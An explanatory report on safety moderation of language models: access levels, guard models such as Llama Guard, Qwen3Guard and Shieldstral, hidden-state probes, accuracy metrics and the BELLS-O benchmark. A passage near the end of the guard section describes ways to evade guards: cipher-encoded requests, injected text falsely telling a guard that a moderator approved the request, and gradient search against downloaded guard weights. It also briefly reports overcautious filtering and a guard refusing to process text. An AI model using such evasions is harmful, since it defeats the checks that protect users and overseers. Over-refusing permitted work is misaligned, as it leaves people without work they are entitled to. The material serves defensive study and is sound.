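# Safety moderation of closed-weight and open-weight AI models: methods, access and trade-offs

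## Who can see what inside a model

Safety moderation of a language model means checking what people ask it and what it answers, and blocking or escalating harmful content, such as instructions for building a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training fails often enough, particularly against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around it), that most commercial services add separate checks around the model.

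The checks a party can run on a model depend on how much of its computation they can observe. The company that runs a closed-weight model keeps the model's parameters, or weights, to itself. These are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output. Everyone else uses the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Three parties therefore have different levels of access: the provider, who runs a closed model; the API customer, who builds a product on that model through the API; and the self-hoster, who runs downloaded weights. The protected model is the model whose conversations a party wants to moderate.

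### One request, from text to answer

When a user sends a request to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through the model's 32 layers in turn. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from its previous value and the vectors of the tokens before it. These vectors are the model's hidden states, or activations. For a 200-token request, the layers compute 6,400 of them, or about 26 million numbers.

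After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token i, whose score is z(i), is exp(z(i)) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. The first run, called the prefill, processes the whole request, and each later run processes one new token.

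A person reading the answer sees only the sampled tokens. If the model gave a 55% chance to a token that starts a helpful answer and 40% to one that starts a refusal, a user who gets the helpful opening can't tell how likely a refusal was.

A safety check can run before, during or after the model's run. Before the run, it can examine only the request (input moderation). *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a filter that screens requests before the prefill, so it works with any model, including one that its operator can reach only through an API. The protected model does no computation on requests that the filter stops.

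Once the model has processed the whole request, a step called prefill, a probe can score the request's hidden states before the first word of the answer appears. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. A classifier can also review the text of the answer as the model writes it. OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while its GPT-5.6 models write. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, generation can pause mid-stream for several seconds while the classifiers review the output.

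A check that runs after the model has finished can cover the complete answer, either alone (output moderation) or together with the request (exchange moderation). More text is available at this point than at any other, but the user must either wait for the whole answer or read it before the check is done.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) gives formulas for the latency, or waiting time, of two moderation setups. In the first, one guard model, a separate model that reads and classifies the text of a conversation, filters requests to the protected model, and another filters its answers. Each step must finish before the next can start, so the latency is the sum of the three models' running times and two network trips. In the second, a probe runs alongside the protected model on the same machine, so the latency is the larger of their two running times. The paper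 reports that its probes ran in under a millisecond, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for typical generation.

The comparison makes the probe look slightly better than it is, because the probe can't score a request until the prefill is over. In Chen's comparison of guard types, probes had a latency of roughly 45 to 90 milliseconds, including prefill. The prefill is wasted only when the probe blocks the request, since the model needs it anyway to answer.

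### Levels of access

Software testers have long sorted their work by how much of a system the tester can observe, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, carried that vocabulary over to AI. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as sampling probabilities or activations. White-box access covers everything: weights, activations, gradients, and the freedom to fine-tune, that is, to continue the model's training on new data. (Gradients measure how the output would shift if the numbers that go into it changed slightly. Developers train models with them, and attackers use them to search for inputs that defeat a model.)

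The line between grey and white is unsettled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it higher up. Both papers concern outside auditors, who want to find out what a model can do. For moderation the word "grey" is too coarse in any case, since it covers two signals that support quite different checks. Four levels serve better:

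1. Text only. The party has the request and the answer.
2. Text plus some token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) sets out the usual form: the API returns the log-probability of each token in the answer (the natural logarithm of its probability, so −0.69 for a chance of one half) and, on request, those of up to five of the likeliest tokens at each position. The other 128,000 or so stay out of view.
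3. Hidden states, at some or all layers.
4. Full weights with gradients. From these a party can compute everything on the levels above, and it can also retrain the model.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can read its hidden states, but a provider could also share the hidden states without releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues call the furthest version of this "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run arbitrary procedures on the model through the provider's servers but cannot copy the parameters. An API that returns hidden states or runs a customer's own probe is therefore technically possible, and whether to offer one is a commercial and security decision.

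Some evidence suggests that the third level is worth having. *Activation Monitoring* compared probes with text classifiers and found that they were competitive in accuracy and made uncorrelated errors, so a party that can run both should catch items that either one alone would miss. Khatri and colleagues argue that a defender with only a text filter is limited to the same interface as the attacker, while hidden states give the defender a signal that the attacker cannot observe.

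That argument holds for closed models, but Khatri and colleagues tested their probes on Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker could therefore compute the same hidden states and would lack only the probe.

### Closed to whom

Customers cannot see inside a closed model, but the provider runs it on machines it controls and can record any hidden state, attach any probe and compute any gradient.

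The information customers receive beyond text varies by model and setting, and OpenAI now provides less of it with its strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Customers can request them from the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only with reasoning switched off, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's guide. Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability fields as ignored. A customer who requests log-probabilities through the layer gets an ordinary answer without them and no error. The layer also does not return the text of Claude's reasoning.

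A customer can estimate a token's hidden probability by sending the same request many times. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) sends the same context m times and uses the share of the m draws in which the token comes next as the estimate. Rare tokens take many requests to estimate, since one with a true probability of 1% appears on average once in a hundred requests.

Providers have a reason to withhold log-probabilities, activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can let an outsider work out architectural details such as the length of the hidden vectors, and that activations and gradients raise the risk further, possibly as far as recovering parts of the weights. They think companies can mostly contain the risk with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and on-site review. These safeguards suit a handful of vetted evaluators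 but would be hard to extend to every business with an API key. Even the evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.

The provider also runs checks that the customer cannot inspect. According to OpenAI's release entry for GPT-6 Astra, an asynchronous monitor looks for signs of misalignment during agent work and can raise safety alerts or stop a conversation for review. Casper and colleagues list as a limit of black-box access that an outsider cannot study an input or output filter separately from the model behind it. A customer who gets a refusal may be unable to tell whether the filter or the model produced it.

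Any party that hosts an open-weight model can observe its internal computations. A business that uses the same model through a hosting company's API sees only text and perhaps a few probabilities, because the hosting company runs the computation.

The table compares four methods across the three parties. An output classifier is narrower than a guard model because it scores only the answer, often while the model is still generating it. A token-probability check looks for suspicious probabilities, such as a refusal that was nearly as likely as the answer the user got.

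| Method | What it needs | Provider of a closed model | API customer of a closed model | Self-hoster of an open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Text of the request, the answer or both | Yes | Yes, on the customer's own servers or as a rented service | Yes |
| Output classifier | Text of the answer | Yes, including reasoning that the API withholds | Yes, for the text that the API returns | Yes |
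| Token-probability check | Probabilities of possible next tokens | Yes, for the whole vocabulary | Only where the API returns them, and then a few per position | Yes, for the whole vocabulary |
| Probe | Hidden states | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column shows what a self-hoster can choose to do. No provider enforces any of it on a downloaded model, and a self-hoster can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

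### Measuring a moderator

Most moderators score how likely an item is to be harmful and flag every item whose score is at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Every accuracy figure for a moderator therefore applies only to a particular threshold, unless the metric averages over all thresholds.

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that the moderator flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Chen's test set contains 238 harmless items, many of them legal questions full of alarming words, such as whether a type of post counts as a crime under a given article of law. Before adaptation, a small model flagged 85 of them, a false-positive rate of 35.7%. After Chen adapted it to such questions, it flagged one, or 0.42%.

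Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. On BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with harm labels, the probe that Khatri and colleagues trained reached a precision of 0.841 and a detection rate of 0.814, for an F1 of 0.827.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Moderators with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false-positive rates. If a moderator scores 2% of harmless items above every harmful one and ranks everything else perfectly, its AUROC is 0.98, but an operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1% would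 catch nothing with it. Another moderator with the same AUROC could catch 98% of harmful items with no false positives, if its only errors were scoring the other 2% below every harmless item.

Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, depends heavily on how common harmful items are, unlike detection rate and false-positive rate, which each describe only one group of items. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its moderator catches 95 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the moderator also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so precision is about 1%, with more than a hundred false alarms for each harmful request caught. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless requests, and precision rises to about 16%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for a flagged request to be as likely harmful as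 harmless.

The harm from 10,000 false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag blocks the request, the operator refuses 10,000 legitimate requests. If it sends the request to a second, better check, the operator pays for 10,000 extra checks per million requests, which may be affordable.

Benchmarks rarely have this mix of harmful and harmless items, so their precision and F1 figures are a poor guide to performance on such traffic. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the moderator with the 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. On the million requests, its F1 is about 0.02. Chen's adapted model was tested on 607 items, about 61% of them harmful. It caught 363 of the 369 harmful items and raised one false alarm, for a precision of 99.7%. At the same rates, it would catch 98 of the 100 harmful requests in the million and flag about 4,200 harmless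 ones, for a precision just above 2%.

They might not hold, because one false alarm in 238 items gives only a rough estimate of the rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.3%, which includes both the 0.05% and the 1% in the example. Showing that a moderator's false-positive rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless items with no false alarms, and more if any occur.

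## Separate guard models that read only the text

A guard model needs only text from the protected model, so providers, API customers and self-hosters can all use one. Many guards are open-weight, so an API customer can run one on its own servers and read every token probability the guard computes, even if the closed model it protects returns none.

### From conversation to verdict

Many later guards share a design that Meta introduced in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took Llama 2, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on labelled conversations. For each check, a program fills in a template with four parts:

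1. The task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's.
2. The policy, a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what each one covers.
3. The conversation.
4. The output format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must list the numbers of the violated categories.

In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct verdict is "safe" if the task is to judge the user, and "unsafe", with the number for criminal planning, if the task is to judge the assistant. The same model therefore moderates both inputs and exchanges, and only the wording of the template changes.

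The filled-in template stops at the point where the guard would write its first word. The guard processes the template once and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program can let the guard write its verdict, or it can turn the probabilities into a score. For a guard that answers yes or no to the question of whether the text is harmful, the usual score is

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

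Suppose the guard gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, "no" 0.20, and other tokens the remaining 0.20. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 flags the item, while one with a threshold of 0.8 lets it through.

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, because softmax divides both by the same sum, which cancels. The score is 0.5 when the logits are equal and 0.9 when the "yes" logit is about 2.2 higher.

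The chance that an item with a given score is harmful depends, like precision, on how common harmful items are. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean a 75% chance that the item is harmful, and an operator has to set the threshold using its own traffic.

### A fixed list of harm categories

Llama Guard's policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Some descriptions are strict. For example, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, even a supportive reply counts as unsafe unless it links to health resources.

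Meta's red team, staff who test models by attacking them, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses under this policy, and Inan and colleagues trained the guard on three quarters of them. To make the guard follow the list in the template rather than memorise the six categories, they removed unviolated categories from the list in some examples. In others they removed every violated category and changed the label to "safe". An operator can therefore drop a category, or add new ones with two to four examples of each.

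A guard of this type works best on the list it was trained on. Llama Guard 4, a later version with 12 billion parameters, applies its own policy by default. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had to override that default to test the model on the rules of the social network Bluesky.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in 2025 with up to 8 billion parameters, also has a fixed list, but it adds a middle verdict. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the version for complete texts labels each item "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and names one of nine categories. The nine include copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics", which covers deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events and public figures. When it judges an answer, it also reports whether the protected model refused. (A second version, for checking answers token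 by token, belongs with the methods that work during generation.)

Annotators rarely use a middle label consistently, so the team derived theirs, "controversial", from disagreement between models. They had noticed that a guard trained on more safe examples becomes more permissive. They split the training data in half and trained two guards on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Both guards labelled the second half, and the team marked the items on which the guards disagreed as "controversial". The team repeated the process with the halves swapped.

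An operator can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests to a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Aegis, which has a stricter policy, strict mode did better, with an F1 of 91.4% compared with 76.0% in loose mode.

The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0% over seven sets of English requests, but this uses the better mode for each set. The average is about 86.2% with strict mode on every set and about 86.3% with loose mode. Both are slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a competing guard with a single setting. The 90.0% figure is fair only for an operator who already knows which mode suits its policy. A guard that returns a score allows finer adjustment, since the operator can set the threshold anywhere.

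### A question the operator writes

A cybersecurity research tool and a mental-health service need different rules for the same text. With Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, the operator writes each rule as a yes-or-no question when it sends the text. The model has no built-in list of rules.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a template with three fields. "Instruct" sets the context and the strictness, "Query" holds one question, and "Document" holds the text or image to judge. In the example on the model's Hugging Face page, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0*, the instruction is to act as a strict moderator with a low tolerance threshold, the question is whether the content promotes physical violence, and the document is an exchange in which a user asks how to hurt someone without getting caught and the assistant starts to help.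 The model computes a single token, and the program turns the logits for "yes" and "no" into the score above, with a default threshold of 0.5.

Most of the work went into the training data, which contains about 54.1 million examples. The team took about 45.2 million of them from public text datasets with conflicting labels and converted them all into yes-or-no questions. Another 4.5 million involve images.

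The remaining 4.4 million teach the guard to tell similar rules apart. To make them, another language model rewrote harmless texts to break one rule but not a closely related one, and wrote a question about each rule. Each text appeared in training with both questions, one answered "yes" and the other "no", so a guard that had learned only to recognise unpleasant text would get half of these wrong.

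On a validation set of detailed rules, a version trained only on public data had a precision of 90.8% but a detection rate of 46.0%, for an F1 of 61.1%. Adding the generated examples raised the detection rate to 95.0% but lowered precision to 75.9%, for an F1 of 84.4%. The final model, which blends the parameters of both versions with a small share of Mistral's general-purpose model, had an F1 of 88.7%.

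Mistral compared Shieldstral with nine other guards on text, and the table shows six of the ten. The averages for the four guards other than Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard come from The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. The columns for English and Indonesian requests cover two multilingual benchmarks.

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Average F1 on text | F1, English requests | F1, Indonesian requests |
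|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3 | 84.9% | 91.4% | 55.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 | 84.9% | 87.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 84.0% | 85.6% | 65.1% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety (Nvidia) | 4 | 83.3% | 88.7% | 77.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 69.1% | 56.9% | 42.8% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 9 | 54.7% | 52.0% | 44.7% |

Shieldstral's average score matched that of a model almost seven times its size. But the top four models are within 1.6 points of each other, and the test's design could account for gaps that small. For example, Qwen3Guard's score is the mean of its strict and loose modes, although an operator would use only one of them.

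A separate test used 52 detailed harm categories that do not match the training categories one to one. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3%, behind gpt-oss-safeguard at 94.1% and Nemotron-3.5-Safety at 91.8%. Both of those models wrote out reasoning before they answered, which takes longer. The test may favour Shieldstral somewhat, because Mistral generated the test items with a rewriting method it had also used for part of the training data, although with different categories and language models.

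In the same test, Llama Guard 4, a fixed-list guard, was scored against rules other than its own. Its F1 was 90.3% on hacking and 80.1% on physical violence, but 0% on kidnapping because it did not correctly flag any kidnapping items.

Asking one question per call takes a lot of compute when an operator has many rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* applied Bluesky's policy by calling Shieldstral ten times for each post, once per label, with the full policy in every call. It counted a post as safe if all ten scores were below 0.5, and otherwise assigned the label with the highest score.

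A newer type of guard is designed to avoid the repeated calls. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes PolicyLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that reads an operator's policy and returns scores for several categories in one pass. Ponak and colleagues say it is fast enough for live chat.

Operators also have to host Shieldstral themselves. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* states that no Mistral API endpoint exists for it. The model fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, which most businesses can afford to rent, but the operator has to keep it running.

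### Reasoning over a written policy

Shieldstral answers in one token, so it has to process even a hard case in a single pass. Other guards write out their reasoning first. ShieldLM, an earlier guard, also takes the operator's rules, but its template, which *SafePyramid* (2026) reproduces, asks for the verdict before the analysis. The analysis can therefore explain the verdict to a human reader but cannot improve it.

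OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as open weights, in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. It takes a policy and a piece of content, writes its reasoning, and then gives a conclusion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary classifiers, which learn from thousands of labelled examples and are not given the policy behind the labels. An operator can change the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard by editing a document, whereas an ordinary classifier has to be retrained on new labels.

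OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing the policy into four sections: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". Early testing suggests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies into one prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy, so an operator with many rules must choose between making more calls and getting less accurate answers.

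The output can be a single character, 0 or 1, or a longer record with the rules the content broke and a short rationale. A moderation team can read the reasoning to learn why the model flagged something, and can often find a badly worded rule this way. However, the guide's formats do not include a numerical score. An operator who runs the weights could use the probability of the final "1" as a score, but it would depend on the reasoning the model had just written, which might differ on a second run.

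OpenAI names two limitations of the tool. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate, and the tool's reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses an internal version for its own services, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. It reduces the compute needed by using smaller classifiers to select which content the tool checks, which is a form of cascade.

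In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to reason. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 conversations with the correct labels and had it write the steps leading to each label, about 460,000 steps in all. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write such steps before giving a verdict.

Next they had the trained model answer each item several times. Items that it answered both rightly and wrongly lie close to its decision boundary, so the team trained it further to prefer the right answers on those items, giving more weight to the ones it got wrong more often. The largest version averaged an F1 of 81.1% over six sets of requests, compared with 78.0% for WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters that does not reason.

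Reasoning before answering improves a guard model but makes it much slower. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner at 4,408 milliseconds per query, against 111 for Llama Guard 3, which answers directly. A user would notice a delay of over four seconds before each answer.

Sai and colleagues' own guard, CoLaGuard, reasons in its hidden states instead of writing its reasoning out. A model ordinarily turns its last hidden state into a token and takes that token as its next input. CoLaGuard feeds back the hidden state itself, blended with an average of the tokens it was about to predict, and does this six times before giving a verdict. To build it, they started from a guard that wrote out its reasoning and replaced the written steps one at a time. CoLaGuard uses only its own hidden states, so it still needs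 only text from the protected model.

CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds and had a combined F1 of 83.78%, against 83.77% for GuardReasoner and 75.55% for Llama Guard 3. With its hidden reasoning steps switched off, the same model still reached 80.92%, so much of its advantage over Llama Guard 3 probably comes from its training data. Operators can no longer read the reasoning, and Sai and colleagues note that this may make it harder to notice biases the guard picked up from its training examples.

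### A general-purpose model as judge

An operator can also skip the specialised guard and put the policy and the conversation into a prompt for an ordinary model such as GPT or Claude. This needs no training or hardware, and the model an API customer uses as the judge may be as capable as the one it protects. The customer pays for a full model call on every check, and if the API does not return token probabilities, the customer gets a label with no score.

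The best comparison in Liu and colleagues' paper is with models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would do. On the same six sets of requests, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 70.0%, and 78.0% when it reasoned first. Reasoning raised GPT-4's average only from 76.6% to 76.9%.

Results also varied a lot between test sets. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged answers, its F1 was 84.8% on XSTest, a set built to catch excessive caution, but 10.7% on WildGuardTest. An operator who had tested it only on XSTest would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

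More recently, OpenAI compared its gpt-oss-safeguard models with gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model. The specialised models did better on a test where models had to apply several policies at once and counted as correct only if they got every one right. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better. OpenAI was testing its own models, but the result is plausible because training on the task can make up for a large difference in size.

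### Hosted moderation endpoints

The easiest option for a customer is to call a moderation service that someone else runs. OpenAI's Moderation API, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and the Perspective API all take text and return judgements, usually a score for each category. The customer can choose a threshold for each score but can't change what the categories mean.

Inan and colleagues listed the shortcomings of these three services as of 2023. None distinguished between a user's request and an assistant's answer. Each enforced a fixed policy, and customers could not fine-tune the models because they had only API access. The models were also small. Some of this may have changed, but customers still depend on the services' operators to make such changes.

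A service with a fixed policy can score very differently depending on the test. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's endpoint had an F1 of 79.0% on OpenAI's own moderation dataset, 25.4% on ToxicChat, and 9.6% on the requests in HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for help with harmful acts. In 2023 the endpoint's categories included hate, harassment and threats. A politely worded request for help with a crime contains none of these, which is probably why the endpoint missed so many of the HarmBench requests.

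Fixed policies can also block too much. The Decoder reports that a medical physicist called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unusable because his work often includes the word "nuclear". According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the model's safety filter sent 8 to 9% of tasks to a weaker model. The Decoder presents operator-written rules as a way to limit such mistakes. This works for an operator that controls its own filter, but a customer of a closed model can't replace the provider's filter with Shieldstral. Any guard the customer adds runs on top of the provider's checks, so it can only block more.

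### Where reading the text is not enough

A guard is usually much smaller than the model it protects, and it can fail to understand a request that the protected model understands. If a user writes in a cipher that only the protected model can decode, the text is meaningless to the guard, so the guard is unlikely to flag it. Checking the answer helps if the answer is in plain language, but the user can get around this check by asking for a reply in the same cipher.

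Shieldstral's F1 falls from 91.4% on English requests to 55.5% on Indonesian ones, and averages 68.7% over the less common languages in the same test. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, since all nine of the other guards also did worse on the Indonesian requests than on the English ones, and Shieldstral reached 94.1% on Indonesian answers. But the larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost only about 9 points, compared with Shieldstral's 36. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) lists both language coverage and longer documents as areas of continuing work.

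A bigger guard does not fix the second weakness, which is that a guard judges the text without access to the protected model's computation. When it checks a request, it has to predict how the protected model will respond. The same borderline question about medicines may get a careful answer from one model and a dangerous one from another. The Qwen Team suspects that this explains why guards and benchmarks disagree more about requests than about answers. Some benchmarks treat borderline requests as safe on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others count them as harmful.

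In exchange moderation, the guard reads the answer instead of predicting it from the prompt, but it may still not see all the relevant text. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can contain harmful material that the final answer leaves out. A self-hoster can pass the reasoning to a guard, but an API customer can't check reasoning that the provider withholds. Guards also need training on this kind of text. On a test set of reasoning traces and answers, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 59.3%, while Qwen3Guard, which was trained on such traces, had 84.0%.

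An attacker can also target the guard directly. The guard receives its policy and the conversation as one sequence of tokens, so a user can include text addressed to the guard, such as a false statement that a moderator has already approved the request. If the guard is a popular open-weight model, the attacker can download its weights and use gradients to search for wording that it scores as safe. Keeping the protected model closed does not prevent this. The operator can make the search less reliable by not disclosing its policy and threshold, but the attacker still has a copy of the guard.

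## Measured accuracy, speed and cost of text-only moderators

Most of the scores in the previous section come from developers testing their own guards. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently tested 33 moderation systems from 17 developers. None of its authors sells such systems. They first published the results in June 2026 and have since revised them.

Some of the 33 systems are guard models such as Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, hosted endpoints and commercial detectors, all built for moderation. The rest are general models, such as GPT and Claude, prompted to act as judges. The team measured detection rate, false-positive rate, latency and cost for every system on the same items. If one system catches 95% of harmful items at a dollar and three seconds per call, it can't replace one that catches 90% at a tenth of a cent and a tenth of a second, even though the two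 would sit side by side in an accuracy ranking.

### How BELLS-O tests a moderator

The first test set has 1,400 requests, with 100 for each of 11 harm categories and 300 harmless ones. The categories include chemical and biological weapons, self-harm, privacy and academic cheating. For most categories, the team wrote 30 requests, took 40 from public datasets, and had a language model generate the other 30. They left out borderline requests.

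The second set contains 1,300 requests, each with an answer that the system has to judge. The requests are the same as in the first set, except that hate speech is left out because most hate-speech items are statements to which a model can add little. A language model without safety training wrote the harmful answers after being told to be as harmful as possible.

Each guard model received the items in its own format. Every general model received the same short prompt, with instructions to judge whether the text is harmful and answer only 1 or 0. The team set the models' reasoning to the lowest level available because longer reasoning would have slowed the general models further.

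Results barely changed across five runs of both sets. The number of test items limits precision much more than the variation between runs. A system that flags none of the 300 harmless requests could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. On a service with 100 harmful requests per million, it could therefore raise anywhere from zero to about 13,000 false alarms per million requests.

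### Clear requests and answers

The table shows eight of the systems. Detection and false-positive rates cover both sets. Latency and cost are for requests, which each system handled one at a time.

| System | Type | Requests: detected | Requests: false positives | Answers: detected | Answers: false positives | Seconds per request | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict mode) | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
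| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| ministral-3b (Mistral, open-weight) | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard (commercial detector) | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Specialised | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.34 | Free |
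| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 64.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.68 | $0.11 |

In a 2025 version of the benchmark, general models asked only whether a request was harmful beat the commercial moderation products. The best specialised guards now match the best general models at detecting clear cases, and the typical specialised system is about five times faster.

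The 1.4-point gap between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b on requests is too small to establish that one is better. Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard caught 40 requests that gpt-oss-120b missed, and missed 23 that gpt-oss-120b caught. Flagging a request whenever either system did would therefore have caught about 97%, but would have required running both.

Ministral-3b detects the largest share of harmful answers but also flags 6.9% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard detects almost as many harmful answers and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, so it is the better choice for most operators.

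Qwen3Guard leads because of its strict mode, which counts its middle verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. In loose mode it detects only 82.3% of the harmful requests. Strict mode adds no false positives in BELLS-O because the set has no borderline items, but it can add many on real user requests, as the Qwen Team's own results on ToxicChat showed.

Detection rates also vary widely between categories, which the overall rates don't show. OpenAI's endpoint caught 95% of the requests about physical harm but 38% of those about manipulation, a category that covers scams and fraud. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 38% of the self-harm requests and 89% of the harmful answers to them. One plausible reason is that an answer stating a lethal dose is more obviously harmful than a message from someone in distress.

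Accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. Before the main runs, the team tried three prompts on four general models. GPT-5.2 judged 93.9% of the requests correctly with the short prompt and 86.1% with a longer one that described the job of a content moderator, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. Both changes are larger than the 4.5-point gap between first and tenth place in detection on requests. The team kept the short prompt for every model to avoid steering any of them towards the team's own categories, and it acknowledges that this understates Sonnet 4.6's performance. An operator who wants to use a general model as a judge should probably test several prompts before comparing models.

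Some general models also fail to give a verdict. The smaller gpt-oss-20b returned nothing usable for 19.7% of the requests, mostly because it refused to process the text. The detection and false-positive rates exclude these cases, so they overstate the model's usefulness. An operator has to decide whether to count a refusal as a flag.

### Why speed and price do not come together

The cost per request of running a guard on a rented graphics card is the rental price multiplied by the time the request takes. The team rented an H100, an Nvidia data-centre card, for $2.39 an hour. At 0.19 seconds per request, Qwen3Guard costs about 13 cents per 1,000 requests, twice as much as gpt-oss-120b through a hosting company's API.

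A card can also process many requests at once. With 512 requests at a time on an older, cheaper card, Qwen3Guard's average time per request fell to about 10 milliseconds and its cost to 0.4 cents per 1,000. Gpt-oss-120b then costs about 15 times as much. But each request has to wait for the whole batch, which takes about five seconds, so an operator cannot get both the 0.19 seconds and the 0.4 cents. Large batches suit a nightly review of stored conversations better than a live chat.

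Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard Multilingual 8B V1 NIM Performance* shows the same trade-off for one of the company's own guards on a single card. Average latency was 136 milliseconds with one request at a time and 1,922 milliseconds with 50 at once, about 14 times as long, while the card's total output rose only from about 67 to 231 tokens per second. With 100 requests at once, latency reached 3,562 milliseconds, so a latency figure is of little use without the load at which it was measured.

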